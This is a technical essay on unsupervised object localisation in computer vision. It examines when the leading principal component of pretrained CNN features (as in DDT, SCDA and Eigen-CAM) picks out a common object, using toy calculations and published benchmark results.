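Other ways of rounding the relaxed solution have approximation guarantees. *Approximating K-means-type clustering via semidefinite programming* describes a procedure, also based on principal component analysis, that for two clusters gives a K-means objective at most twice the minimum. But a low objective does not mean that one of the clusters is the object. K-means uses no information about objects or about where a cell lies in the picture, so its best split may be between two kinds of background.

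### How large the object has to be

We can see when this happens by varying the object's share $p$ of the toy image. The descriptors are still (0, 0) for sky, (6, 0) for grass and (3, 5) for the object, and sky and grass each cover half of the remaining area. The covariance between the channels remains zero. Channel 2, which separates the object from everything else, has variance $25p(1-p)$. Channel 1, which separates sky from grass, has variance $9(1-p)$.

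| Object's share of the cells | Variance between object and background | Variance between sky and grass | What the leading direction separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.25 | 8.10 | sky from grass |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 7.20 | sky from grass |
| 0.36 | 5.76 | 5.76 | tie |
| 0.50 | 6.25 | 4.50 | object from background |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.80 | object from background |

The object axis has the larger variance only when $25p > 9$, so the object must cover more than 36% of the cells. If it covers 20%, the leading direction is (1, 0). Grass then scores +3, sky −3 and the object zero, with the signs for grass and sky swapped if the eigenvector has the opposite sign. The scores separate grass from sky instead of object from background, even though the object's descriptors differ from the background's as much as before.

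Exact k-means fails at the same point. When the object covers 20% of the cells, separating it from the background costs 7.2, while separating the grass from everything else costs only 4.53. The second split becomes the cheaper one exactly when $p$ falls below 0.36, so the relaxation is not to blame. (The guarantee of at most twice the minimum cost would not help, since 7.2 and 4.53 both satisfy it.)

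The same comparison gives a more general condition. Suppose the background cells vary with variance $v_b$ along one axis perpendicular to $D$, the object cells vary with variance $v_o$ along another, and nothing else varies inside the groups. The contrast between object and background has the largest variance when

$$\frac{v_b}{\lVert D\rVert^2} \;<\; p \;<\; 1 - \frac{v_o}{\lVert D\rVert^2}$$

In the toy image, the lower limit is 9/25 = 0.36, and there is no upper limit below 1 because all the object cells are identical. If the object had two differently coloured halves and $v_o$ were also 9, the upper limit would be 0.64. In a set of close-ups where $p$ exceeded that limit, the leading direction would separate one half of the object from the other. The share $p$ is calculated over the whole pool, so a few large aeroplanes can compensate for many small ones.

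If the object does determine the leading direction, the second component depends on whether the object features or the background features vary more. Wei and colleagues show the second component for a few pictures of dogs, aeroplanes and trains, where it separates parts of the object, such as a dog's head from its torso. In *Weakly-supervised Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Object Discovery*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show example pictures where the second and third components follow the background instead. They use a transformer and compute the components from one picture at a time, so the difference could come from whether pictures are pooled, the network or the choice of pictures.

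DDT's low accuracy on bottles and other small objects is consistent with the lower limit, but this is weak evidence because the coarse grid also hurts accuracy more on small objects. Wei and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues, which would be more informative. If the leading eigenvalue were close to the next one, the direction would be near a switch like the one at 0.36.

### Varied backgrounds

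A varied background raises $v_b$, so the object needs a larger share to determine the leading direction. In the toy image, increasing the difference between grass and sky in channel 1 from 6 to 8 raises the minimum share from 0.36 to 0.64, provided the object stays halfway between them.

The object rarely lies exactly halfway between two kinds of background. Suppose it covers 20% of the cells and has the descriptor (4, 5), which makes it slightly more like grass. The difference between the object mean and the background mean is now $D = (1, 5)$, mostly in channel 2, but the leading direction is about (0.98, 0.22), mostly in channel 1. The variance inside the groups is 7.2 in channel 1, very close to $\lambda_1 = 7.54$, so the formula for the tilt greatly magnifies the small difference in that channel.

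The scores are then about −3.3 for sky, +2.5 for grass and +1.7 for the object. Because the grass and the object both have positive scores, DDT draws one box around both if they touch. A person looking only at the object cells might wrongly conclude that the direction separates the object from the background.

The same failure occurs if half of the pictures show the object surrounded only by sky and the other half show it surrounded only by grass, because the covariance matrix doesn't depend on which picture a cell came from. If the object is at (3, 5) and makes up 20% of the cells, grass scores +3, and DDT marks all the grass in the grass pictures. No cell in the sky pictures has a positive score, so DDT's rule would wrongly classify the object as missing from them.

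Lv and colleagues tried to make the background less varied by fine-tuning DINO on photographs from DUTS, a dataset for detecting the most eye-catching object in a picture, without using its annotations. One part of the training objective groups similar pictures and pulls their features together. Another requires the same spot to have matching features in two altered versions of one photograph. They argue that this training makes background descriptors more alike, while object descriptors may still vary, and they assume that the object is then the most distinctive component of the picture.

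They compared the resulting regions with hand-drawn outlines. The table gives the average IoU, computed from pixels instead of boxes.

| Features, with the leading component of each picture | CUB-200 | ECSSD | DUTS | DUT-OMRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO as pretrained | 65.7 | 64.7 | 46.1 | 41.4 |
| DINO after more of its usual training, on DUTS photographs | 51.7 | 55.6 | 36.7 | 34.1 |
| DINO after the training of Lv and colleagues | 77.8 | 72.7 | 59.9 | 53.6 |

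The improvement over pretrained DINO is between 8 and 14 points. Exposure to the DUTS photographs cannot explain it, because continuing DINO's usual training on them made the regions worse. The results are consistent with the idea that background variation obscures the object, but they don't isolate that effect. Lv and colleagues do not report the variances, and their training may also have increased the difference $D$ between object and background. After training, the method still marks background regions that look like objects and misses objects that do not stand out.

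### A few channels with high variance

Principal component analysis depends on the scale of the channels. Multiplying one channel's values by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred without changing the information it contains.

This disadvantages a contrast that involves many channels if each contributes only a little. Suppose the object covers 20% of the cells and exceeds the background by 1 in each of 100 channels. The squared length of $D$ is 100, so the between-group variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. Another channel, with the value 50 in 1% of the cells and zero in the rest, has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,500, or about 24.8. If nothing else varies and the two patterns are uncorrelated, the leading direction is that single channel, and the score map marks only the 1% of cells where it responds.

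Dividing each channel by its standard deviation before the calculation would remove this advantage and give a channel with faint, random responses as much weight as any other. In the toy image, both channels would then have variance 1, and because they are uncorrelated, there would be no unique leading direction. DDT uses the covariances without rescaling, so its results depend on the relative sizes that the channels' responses happened to have after the network was trained.

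### What subtracting the mean does

The same calculation without subtracting the mean gives a very different direction. It replaces the covariance matrix with the average of $\mathbf{x}_k\mathbf{x}_k^\top$, which is

$$M = C + \bar{\mathbf{x}}\bar{\mathbf{x}}^\top$$

The extra term adds $\lVert\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$ along the direction of the mean descriptor. In the original toy image, where the object fills half of the cells, this is 15.25, more than twice the largest variance in $C$. The leading direction of $M$ is about (0.73, 0.68), only three degrees away from the mean descriptor (3, 2.5). Without centring, a channel with the value 7 in every cell would strongly influence the direction, whereas with centring it has no influence. Wei and colleagues describe the direction as showing what the images share, which therefore fits the uncentred calculation better than the centred one they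 use.

| Part of the image | Descriptor | DDT score | First uncentred component | Second uncentred component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | (0, 0) | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | (6, 0) | −2.5 | +4.4 | −4.1 |
| Object | (3, 5) | +2.5 | +5.6 | +1.6 |

No cell has a negative score on the first uncentred component, so a threshold at zero removes only the sky, which scores exactly zero. The contrast between object and grass appears in the second component instead.

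Negative scores would be absent with any set of VGG descriptors, as they are in this example. The descriptors contain no negative numbers, so neither does $M$. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix without negative entries has a leading eigenvector without negative entries, and projecting non-negative descriptors onto it cannot give a negative score. Reversing the eigenvector's sign is equally valid, and then no score can be positive.

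This probably explains a comment in the source code of AiTLAS, a software toolbox for Earth observation. Its function for reducing one picture's activations to a single map subtracts the mean before the decomposition. According to the comment, this seems important because the resulting image is otherwise negative. Without centring, the values are all negative when the numerical library returns the eigenvector with the minus sign. Subtracting the mean ensures that a map has both positive and negative cells, unless all its scores are zero, but the eigenvector's sign remains arbitrary.

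The PSOL paper by Zhang and colleagues prints DDT's score without the mean, as

$$H_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} G_{ij,k}\,P_k$$

where $G$ holds the descriptors and $P$ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, followed by a threshold at zero. If $P$ comes from the centred calculation, this adds the constant $b = P^\top\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ to every DDT score, which moves the threshold without changing the direction.

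The effect depends on the data. In the toy image, $b$ is 2.5, the sky and grass score 0, and the object scores 5, so the result is still correct. In the earlier example with two aeroplane cells and two sky cells, the scores become about 4.9 and 0.7, so all four cells pass and the box covers the whole picture.

The printed formula is probably shorthand. Zhang and colleagues' DDT boxes were too accurate on the mostly small birds of CUB-200 for their program to have marked whole pictures in most cases. The statistics they carried over from the training pictures to the test pictures may also include the mean. Still, a programmer who followed the formula literally could get much worse boxes than DDT's.

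### Eigen-CAM

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, proposed a method that uses the leading component of a single picture. Their aim was to visualise which parts of a picture a network's features respond to. They arrange the activations of the last convolutional layer in a matrix $O$, which can be read as one row per cell and one column per channel, and compute its singular value decomposition:

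$$O = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad L = O\,V_1$$

Here $V_1$ is the first column of $V$, and $L$ contains one value per cell. The published equations do not subtract a mean, so $V_1$ is the leading direction of the uncentred matrix $M$ for that picture. For features without negative values, Eigen-CAM therefore resembles SCDA more than DDT. Eigen-CAM and SCDA both sum one picture's channels with non-negative weights, but SCDA weights all channels equally, while Eigen-CAM gives more weight to channels that respond strongly in it.

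Muhammad and Yeasin scale the map to values between 0 and 255 and keep everything above 5% to 15% of the maximum, depending on the network, rather than everything above zero. They then draw a box around the largest region. In the toy image, the grass scores 78% as high as the object, so any threshold in that range keeps both, and the box is the same as SCDA's.

They tested the boxes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table converts their error rates into percentages of correct boxes. CNN Fixations, one of the methods they compare with, traces strong activations back from the predicted class to points in the image.

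| Network | CAM | CNN Fixations | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 32.81 | 34.30 | 46.98 |
| VGG-16 | 42.80 | 44.78 | 52.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.91 | 42.47 | 53.72 |
| DenseNet-121 | 44.63 | 43.28 | 44.93 |
| ResNet-101 | 51.66 | 45.69 | 44.74 |

Eigen-CAM has the highest score with four of the five networks, but the comparison favours it. The other methods' scores depend on the network predicting the class correctly, whereas Eigen-CAM doesn't use a class, and Muhammad and Yeasin scored it on every picture. In the PSOL comparison, where CAM and DDT were both given the correct class, CAM scored about 7 points higher with VGG-16 than Eigen-CAM does here, and DDT about 9 points higher. DDT's lead can't be attributed to centring alone, because DDT also pooled the pictures of each class and used a different threshold.

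Because Eigen-CAM does not use the classifier's output, it can still locate an object that the network misclassifies. In one example, VGG-16 assigned a photograph a probability of 0.54 for dogsled and 0.13 for collie, and Eigen-CAM still marked the collie. Muhammad and Yeasin also altered pictures slightly so that the network misclassified them. In the two examples they show, Eigen-CAM's maps hardly changed, while the maps from two methods that depend on the predicted class did change.

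Later variants include KPCA-CAM and SegEigenCAM, both listed on PyPI's *grad cam*, the page of a Python library for such maps. KPCA-CAM replaces the linear components with kernel principal component analysis, which can follow curved patterns in the data. SegEigenCAM multiplies the activations by the absolute values of the gradients before the decomposition, then corrects the sign of the result. The gradients measure how strongly each activation affects the network's output, so SegEigenCAM depends on that output, unlike Eigen-CAM and DDT.

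## What the direction says about the network's features

Wei and colleagues conclude from the accuracy of DDT's boxes that a pretrained network's activations can act as a detector for the common object. An accurate box shows that the high scores fall on the object, but not why. An aeroplane might score highly because it excites many channels at once, resembles things in the network's training photographs, is the object these pictures have in common, or is in the middle of the frame.

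### Four readings

One interpretation is that the leading direction measures how strongly the layer responds overall. Wei and colleagues built SCDA on this idea, expecting an object wherever many channels are active together. If the direction measures only overall strength, DDT's direction should be close to SCDA's all-ones direction for every image set, and a dog in a bicycle photograph could score as highly as the bicycle.

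On the trained-object reading, training on ImageNet has led objects in general to activate a shared pattern of channels, though some channels may be more active than others. The direction should then be much the same for dogs and trains, and things unlike any training category should score low.

If the direction represents the category of the common object, it is specific to the image set. A direction computed from pictures of dogs should then work badly on trains. In the photograph that shows both a dog and a bicycle, the dog should score high when the other pictures show dogs and low when they show bicycles.

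One interpretation is that a cell's score depends on its position in the picture. Since most subjects are near the centre, a direction that marks the middle of the frame would often mark the object.

One direction can fit several of these readings to some degree. Four measurements would help to separate them.

| Reading | Angle to the all-ones direction | Angle between directions from different classes | Boxes after scaling descriptors to unit length | Boxes from an untrained network |
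|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | small | small | much worse | still fairly good |
| Trained objects | could be large | small | about the same | much worse |
| Category | could be large | large | about the same | much worse |
| Position | could be large | small | depends on how the channels carry position | still fairly good for centred objects |

Wei and colleagues report none of these measurements for DDT in either their conference paper or their longer paper. Cao and Wu made the last measurement, but on SCDA's channel sum.

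### Measuring the angles

For $d$ channels, the angle $\theta$ between the leading direction and the all-ones direction follows from

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top\boldsymbol{\xi}_1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For comparison, a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value with the all-ones direction, so the two are nearly perpendicular. If all the weights have the same sign but random sizes (the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution), the cosine is about 0.8 and the angle about 37 degrees. A result near 37 degrees would therefore show little more than that the weights share a sign.

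The angle can also understate how similar the two methods are. What matters for the boxes is whether a cell's DDT score rises and falls with its channel sum. The correlation between them is

$$\rho = \cos\theta\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1}{v}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top C\,\mathbf{1}}{d}$$

where $v$ is the variance along the all-ones direction. No direction has more variance than the leading one, so $\rho$ is at least as large as $\cos\theta$. With an angle of 53 degrees and half as much variance along the all-ones direction as along the leading one, the correlation is 0.85. The two methods would then rank most cells similarly in spite of the large angle. The same caution applies to comparing the directions of two classes, where the correlation between their scores on the same cells is more informative than the angle.

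The published boxes give some indirect evidence that the leading direction is not the all-ones direction. With the same network, DDT was 17 points more accurate than SCDA on VOC 2007. If the leading direction were the all-ones direction, the two methods would differ only in the mean they subtract, which is that of the whole set for DDT and that of one picture for SCDA. That difference alone could affect accuracy, and a run with the all-ones direction and the pooled mean would show by how much. It is less likely to explain the photographs in which SCDA marks a bicycle and a person and DDT marks only the bicycle, because a different threshold can drop only the person if the person's cells have lower sums than the bicycle's, but not otherwise.

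### Scaling descriptors to unit length

Dividing each descriptor by its length removes differences in strength and keeps the proportions between channels. This changes the leading direction in the example with two aeroplane cells, (4, 3) and (3, 4), and two sky cells, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because that direction depends on strength. The aeroplane cells become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the sky cells do not change. The leading direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1), each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. It no longer separates aeroplane from sky, since the sky cells score +0.71 and −0.71 and the aeroplane cells lie between them at ±0.14. The contrast between aeroplane and sky now accounts for only 0.02 of the total variance of 0.28.

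The toy image with sky, grass and an object behaves differently because one channel responds only to the object, and scaling doesn't change that. Scaling turns the grass into (1, 0) and the object into about (0.51, 0.86). The sky stays at zero because it has no length to divide by. The leading direction is still almost exactly (0, 1). The object scores +0.43, the grass −0.40 and the sky −0.45, so DDT's box doesn't change.

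The toy image also shows that which region is "stronger" depends on how strength is defined. SCDA tests the channel sum, which is larger for the object (8) than for the grass (6), but the grass has the larger Euclidean length (6 compared with 5.8).

### Position and padding

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, but its channels can still carry information about position because of the picture's border. Most networks surround each layer's input with zeros so that the grid doesn't shrink, and a filter near the edge covers some of those zeros.

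*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) describes a test in which a small readout network predicts position from the features of a pretrained VGG-16. The readout network did much worse when VGG-16 had no zero padding. It has no padding of its own, and it could not recover noticeable position information without the VGG-16 features. In a larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues also found that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it.

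Position could affect DDT's direction even though DDT pools cells without recording where they came from. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives even when a network averages each channel over the whole grid, because it is spread across the channels. DDT's direction is a list of channel weights, so it could favour channels that respond near the centre. The border is also the same whatever the picture shows, so a contrast between border and centre recurs more reliably than most objects do.

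Such a contrast can arise without any learning. In a uniform picture, a three-by-three filter with random weights that average zero has nine non-zero inputs in the interior, six at an edge and four in a corner. The typical size of its response grows with the square root of that number, so it is about 18% smaller at an edge and 33% smaller in a corner. Later layers repeat the effect and spread it inwards. The channel sums are then highest away from the border, even though the picture contains no object.

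Placing the same photograph in different parts of a larger canvas would test whether DDT's scores depend on position as well as on the object. If they depend only on the object, the high scores should move with it. Running the network on a plain grey picture would show what the padding contributes alone. Averaging the score maps of many pictures would not settle the question, because most objects are in the centre and the average would peak there even if the scores depended only on the object.

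Position cannot be the whole explanation, because DDT with VGG-16 is more accurate on birds than any fixed central box could be. Wei and colleagues also found that pictures without the common object tend to have fewer positive cells, whereas a direction that depended only on position would give the same number for all pictures of the same size. But position may still contribute. When most objects in a set are central, channels that respond to the object vary together with those that respond to the centre, so the leading direction can include both. The predicted boxes would then be less accurate for objects near the edge of the frame.

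### Boxes from a network that has learned nothing

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, replaced the pretrained weights of several networks with random numbers and used SCDA to draw boxes. They repeated each test with three sets of random weights and counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. For comparison, their table includes a box around the whole picture and Faster R-CNN, a detector trained on hand-drawn boxes.

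| Source of the boxes | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 38.8 | 19.1 |
| VGG-16, untrained | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| VGG-19, untrained | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| Inception-V3, untrained | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| ViT-Base (a transformer), untrained | 40.5 | 31.9 |
| ViT-Base, trained on ImageNet | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 58.9 | 96.2 |

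With ResNet-50, training adds only 3 to 4 points. Cao and Wu conclude that convolutional networks have a built-in tendency to respond to objects. They suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that repeated ReLU layers, which set negative responses to zero, suppress the response to smooth regions. A cell with many zeros has a low channel sum, so SCDA treats it as background.

Two experiments support part of this explanation. Replacing ReLU with functions whose output has an upper limit lowered accuracy on CUB-200 from 41.8 to 22.6 with sigmoid and 18.1 with arctan. Removing layers also lowered accuracy. On CUB-200, the first stage of ResNet-50 alone scored 30.5, the first four stages scored 40.1, and a version with twice as many blocks scored 45.0.

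Large responses to texture may matter more than zeros in smooth regions. The network using softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that never outputs an exact zero, scored 51.6 on birds, the highest of all the untrained networks. The functions that worked well all let positive responses grow without limit.

Cao and Wu also conclude that convolutional networks have this tendency and transformers do not, because an untrained ViT-Base does much worse than a trained one. Their results only weakly support this distinction, since the untrained transformer scores within two points of the untrained VGG-16 on both collections.

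Some of the accuracy may come from objects being near the centre of the photographs. Zero padding lowers channel sums near the border, so an untrained network could select a central region in almost any photograph. Cao and Wu compare their boxes with the whole picture but not with a smaller box in the centre. The centre baseline of Xu and colleagues (48.9 on ImageNet, 54.4 on CUB-200) scores no worse than the untrained ResNet-50. The two measures differ, but the comparison makes it doubtful that the untrained network improves much on assuming that objects are central.

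In another experiment, Cao and Wu used masks from an untrained network to help train a new one. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, kept the 8 with the highest channel sums and filled the rest with patches from another photograph. They then trained the new network to produce similar features for the original and the mixture. Training on 10,000 unlabelled photographs this way raised its later object-detection accuracy from 71.6 to 73.2, compared with 72.0 when they chose the 8 patches at random. The masks evidently contain some information about where objects are, although keeping the 8 central patches might have helped as much.

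The small gap between trained and untrained ResNet-50 may also understate the effect of training. Zhang, Li and colleagues obtained 65.0% on CUB-200 with the same trained network and SCDA's procedure, 20 points more than Cao and Wu did. Cao and Wu don't describe keeping only the largest region, a step that adds more than 30 points on CUB-200 with VGG-16. If they skipped this step, their comparison was less likely to show a benefit from training.

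For VGG, the family of networks that Wei and colleagues used, training appears to matter much more. An untrained VGG-16 scores 33.5 on CUB-200, while a trained one scores 76.8 in Wei and colleagues' test of SCDA, although the two tests may differ in other ways. The strength of the response in an untrained network therefore cannot account for most of SCDA's accuracy with VGG-16, and probably cannot account for most of DDT's. Running DDT on a randomly initialised VGG-16, with the same pictures and picture size, would test this directly.

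### Six categories outside the training set

Li and colleagues' six held-out categories test whether the network needs labels for an object before the leading direction can find it.

| Category | Cho and colleagues | SCDA | Li and colleagues | DDT | DDT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmunk | 26.6 | 32.3 | 44.9 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Rhino | 81.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Stoat | 44.2 | 52.9 | 67.3 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
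| Raccoon | 30.1 | 34.0 | 41.8 | 71.8 | 75.7 |
| Rake | 8.3 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| Wheelchair | 35.3 | 28.3 | 39.3 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| Mean | 37.7 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 70.4 |

DDT's lead over SCDA averages 31 points, almost twice its lead on VOC 2007. The gap is largest for wheelchairs, at 40 points. Wei and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' method with VGG-19 features, but its mean rose only to 51.6. The results are evidence that the direction measures more than activation strength, and they show that DDT works without a label for the exact category.

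Wei and colleagues infer that DDT is insensitive to the object category, but the categories they tested resemble ones the network was trained on. The training set included weasels, minks and polecats, which are relatives of the stoat; squirrels and marmots, which resemble chipmunks; elephants and hippopotamuses, which resemble rhinos; and red pandas and badgers, which share some of a raccoon's markings. It also included shovels and brooms, which resemble rakes, and tricycles, rickshaws and barber's chairs, which share parts with wheelchairs. A network that has learned to detect fur, ears, wheels and handles from these categories can respond to the same parts on a new object.

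The number of close relatives does not predict accuracy very well either. All four separate methods do best on rhinos, second best on stoats and worst on rakes, including the method of Cho and colleagues, whose hand-designed features do not depend on ImageNet's labels. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from the pictures, because a rhino is big and compact, while a rake is thin and leaves most of its box empty.

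The direction could therefore be a general pattern for the kinds of object the network was trained on, or it could be specific to each image set. The test cannot distinguish these, because either would give good results on animals with close relatives in the training data. It would help to apply the direction computed from stoats to the wheelchairs, which should work only if the direction is general. It would also help to test objects with no relatives among the thousand categories, because a pattern learned from those categories should work less well on them.

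### Why DDT misses people

Many of the rake and wheelchair pictures also contain people. In the examples Wei and colleagues print, DDT locates the rakes and wheelchairs accurately and ignores the people. They say it does this in all the images, but more than two thirds of the rake boxes are wrong. DDT also does very badly on both VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 when people are the common object.

ImageNet's training categories may explain both results. Only three of the thousand name a kind of person: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Training therefore did little to encourage features that distinguish people in general, so descriptors of people may resemble those of the background. The leading direction would then fail to pick out people, both when they appear beside a wheelchair and when they are the common object in the set.

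DDT beats the method of Cho and colleagues, which uses no ImageNet features, in 16 of the 20 VOC 2007 classes and ties with it on cows. It does worse in the other three classes, including people, where it scores 7.2 compared with 15.3 for their method.

Other evidence points to different causes. SCDA, which uses the same network, marks a person in both the bicycle and dining-table photographs, so people do produce strong responses. The method of Li and colleagues also uses an ImageNet network and finds 24.3% of people, though with help from candidate boxes. Even the 15.3 scored by the method with hand-designed features is low. People in VOC pictures often stand in groups, partly hidden or beside furniture and vehicles, which makes them hard to box with any features.

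A network can also learn features for things nobody labelled. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to name scenes and found units that detect objects, even though the objects had no labels. The network learned to detect them because objects help identify a scene. People could help identify ImageNet's categories in the same way, because pictures of swimming trunks or violins usually include someone wearing or holding them.

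The wheelchair pictures can be explained without the hypothesis. Every picture shows a wheelchair and only some show a person, so wheelchairs can contribute more variance even if the network has excellent features for people. CorLoc is also a poor test of whether DDT leaves out somebody sitting in the chair. If including the sitter makes the box 40% taller, the IoU is still 0.71 and the box counts as correct.

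The failure on people as the common object needs a different explanation, which may be the other objects in the pictures. The person set contains horses, motorbikes, cars and sofas, all of which resemble training categories, and together they could produce more variance than the people do. A small clue is that DDT+ raises DDT's person score from 7.2 to 9.9 on VOC 2007 and from 6.1 to 8.4 on VOC 2012, more than the average gain. Since DDT+ can only shrink DDT's regions, at least some of DDT's failures on people come from marking too much of the image.

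A direct test would change only the training labels and keep the network architecture and the person pictures fixed. If training with many categories of people removed the gap between people and the other classes, the missing labels would be a likely cause. Testing on pictures with a single person and no other object would show whether the surroundings cause the gap.

### Differences between networks and layers

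Zhang and colleagues found that DDT's accuracy on birds ranged from 51.8 to 84.6 across four networks trained on ImageNet. The leading direction can therefore separate objects better in one network than in another, even when both were trained on the same labels. Some of the difference probably comes from the size of the grid, the scale of the channels and the way each network combines neighbouring cells.

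Cao and Wu found that untrained Inception-V3 produces better boxes than untrained ResNet-50, which in turn produces better boxes than untrained VGG-16. DDT with trained networks reverses this order on both ImageNet and CUB-200. If DDT relied mostly on the same built-in response to texture, the order should have been similar. Three networks and two different methods provide limited evidence, but the reversal suggests that DDT's accuracy with VGG-16 depends on something the network learned.

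For Inception-V3, by contrast, neither training on the million labelled photographs nor comparing across pictures seems to have improved the boxes much. SCDA on an untrained Inception-V3 scores 52.2 on ImageNet and 49.6 on CUB-200, and DDT on a trained one scores 51.9 and 51.8, though the two tests used different set-ups.

The best way to distinguish the effect of labels from the effect of training is to compare two copies of one architecture, one trained with labels and one without. A ResNet-50 trained by a self-supervised method such as MoCo or SimCLR learns from photographs without category names. If DDT were as accurate with its features as with those of a ResNet-50 trained with labels, the separation of object from background could not depend on the categories. Cao and Wu trained such self-supervised networks, but they tested them by fine-tuning for classification and detection and did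 not examine the principal components of their features.

The two layers used in DDT+ give some support for the category reading. In Wei and colleagues' examples, only the earlier layer's direction also marks many objects of other kinds. Overall strength, or a general pattern for objects, may dominate the earlier layer, and differences between categories may grow only in the last layer. If so, the angle between the directions of different classes should be larger in the last layer than in the earlier one.

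Cao and Wu found no comparable effect of learned categories for the channel sum. With the first two stages of ResNet-50, the trained version scored 22.1 on CUB-200 and the untrained version scored 29.6. With four stages, both were more accurate, scoring 39.2 and 40.1 respectively.

### When the leading components show the background

In video, the leading principal components can do the opposite of what they do in DDT. Stretcu and Leordeanu introduced a method called VideoPCA in 2015, which Croitoru, Bogolin and Leordeanu (2017), in *Unsupervised learning from video to detect foreground objects in single images*, used to produce training masks. VideoPCA fits principal components to the frames of a video and treats them as a model of the background. It then rebuilds each frame from the leading components and looks for the parts that come out badly. If $\mathbf{y}$ is a frame, $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$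 the average frame and $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1, \dots, \boldsymbol{\xi}_m$ the leading components, the foreground is where the entries of

$$\mathbf{r} = (\mathbf{y}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \boldsymbol{\xi}_j\boldsymbol{\xi}_j^\top(\mathbf{y}-\bar{\mathbf{y}})$$

are large. DDT looks for large scores on the leading component, whereas VideoPCA looks for what the leading components leave out. Croitoru and colleagues explain that foreground objects are smaller than the background and move in more complex ways, so the first components are less likely to capture them.

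This is consistent with DDT because the two methods apply the calculation to different data. In VideoPCA, the features are pixel colours, and each coordinate belongs to a fixed place in the frame. Suppose a bright spot moves through ten positions in ten frames, one per frame. Each position is a separate coordinate, so the spot's variance divides equally among nine directions, with 0.1 in each. If the lighting of the whole frame also rises and falls by 0.5, independently of the spot, all ten coordinates change together. The variance along their common direction is then 2.5, so the leading component is the lighting.

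DDT takes one descriptor from each cell and ignores the cell's position. An aeroplane that appears in ten different places gives similar descriptors each time, so its variance accumulates along one direction. Aeroplanes of different colours also have similar learned features, even though their raw pixels differ.

VideoPCA also depends on the continuity of video. The longer paper, *Unsupervised learning of foreground object detection* (Croitoru, Bogolin and Leordeanu, 2018), notes that finding objects at this first stage would be much harder in a collection of unrelated images, where appearance and location don't change smoothly. DDT works on such collections. A fair comparison would have to use the same features and the same kind of data for both methods.

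VideoPCA also relies on objects being near the centre. Croitoru and colleagues report that it misses the main object when that object is off-centre. They shifted and rescaled its masks so that the network they trained would not learn the same bias.

### Predicting, representing and using

The evidence for DDT can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the leading direction predicts where the object is. DDT's bounding boxes show this for many classes, and it would hold even if the scores depended on texture, activation strength or closeness to the image centre.

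A stronger claim is that the network represents "object", or "aeroplane", along this direction. This requires the score to follow the object even when the properties that usually occur with it change. Experimenters could test this by moving the object to the edge of the frame, replacing its background, scaling the descriptors to unit length, or showing heavily textured surfaces that contain no object. To represent objects in general, the direction would also have to be nearly the same in different image sets. One direction is unlikely to hold everything the network has learned about an object, since the second component separates parts such as a dog's head and torso in Wei and colleagues' examples.

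DDT's boxes provide no evidence for the strongest claim about the direction, that the network uses it to classify, because DDT does not use the classifier. Class activation mapping takes its directions from the classifier's own weights, so the network uses them by construction. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced this method for networks that average each channel over the grid before the last layer. In that paper, a version of GoogLeNet with this averaging step located objects better than the original but classified them less accurately, so better localisation does not imply better classification.

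In a network of this kind, the effect of DDT's direction is easy to calculate. Let $\mathbf{w}_c$ be the weights of class $c$ and $b_c$ its offset, and let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_I$ be the mean descriptor of picture $I$. The score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = \mathbf{w}_c^\top\bar{\mathbf{x}}_I + b_c$$

In a network that averages the last layer's features over all cells and then applies a single linear layer, adding $\alpha\,\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$ to every cell changes the score of class $c$ by $\alpha\,\mathbf{w}_c^\top\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$. If this product is the same for all classes, the predicted probabilities don't change. A completely general signal for objects in the last layer would therefore not affect which class the network predicts. It could affect the prediction in VGG, where several non-linear layers follow, or if it were already present in an earlier layer.

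To test whether a network uses the direction, researchers would have to change the scores and run the remaining layers. Setting every score to zero, by subtracting $s\,\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$ from each descriptor, where $s$ is the cell's score, can miss this use. In a network that averages the grid, the subtraction changes the result only through the picture's mean score, which is zero in the toy image. The classifier's output would therefore stay the same even if it depended heavily on channel 2.

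A better intervention would lower the scores of the object's cells to the level of the background. In the toy image, this changes the object from (3, 5) to (3, 0) and the picture's mean descriptor from (3, 2.5) to (3, 0). Classification should then get worse, and restoring the scores should repair it. Any large change to the features can disrupt a network, so equally large changes along other directions, and the same change applied to background cells, would have to do less damage. The altered descriptors should also stay within the range that real pictures produce, which means, for instance, that they should have no negative values.

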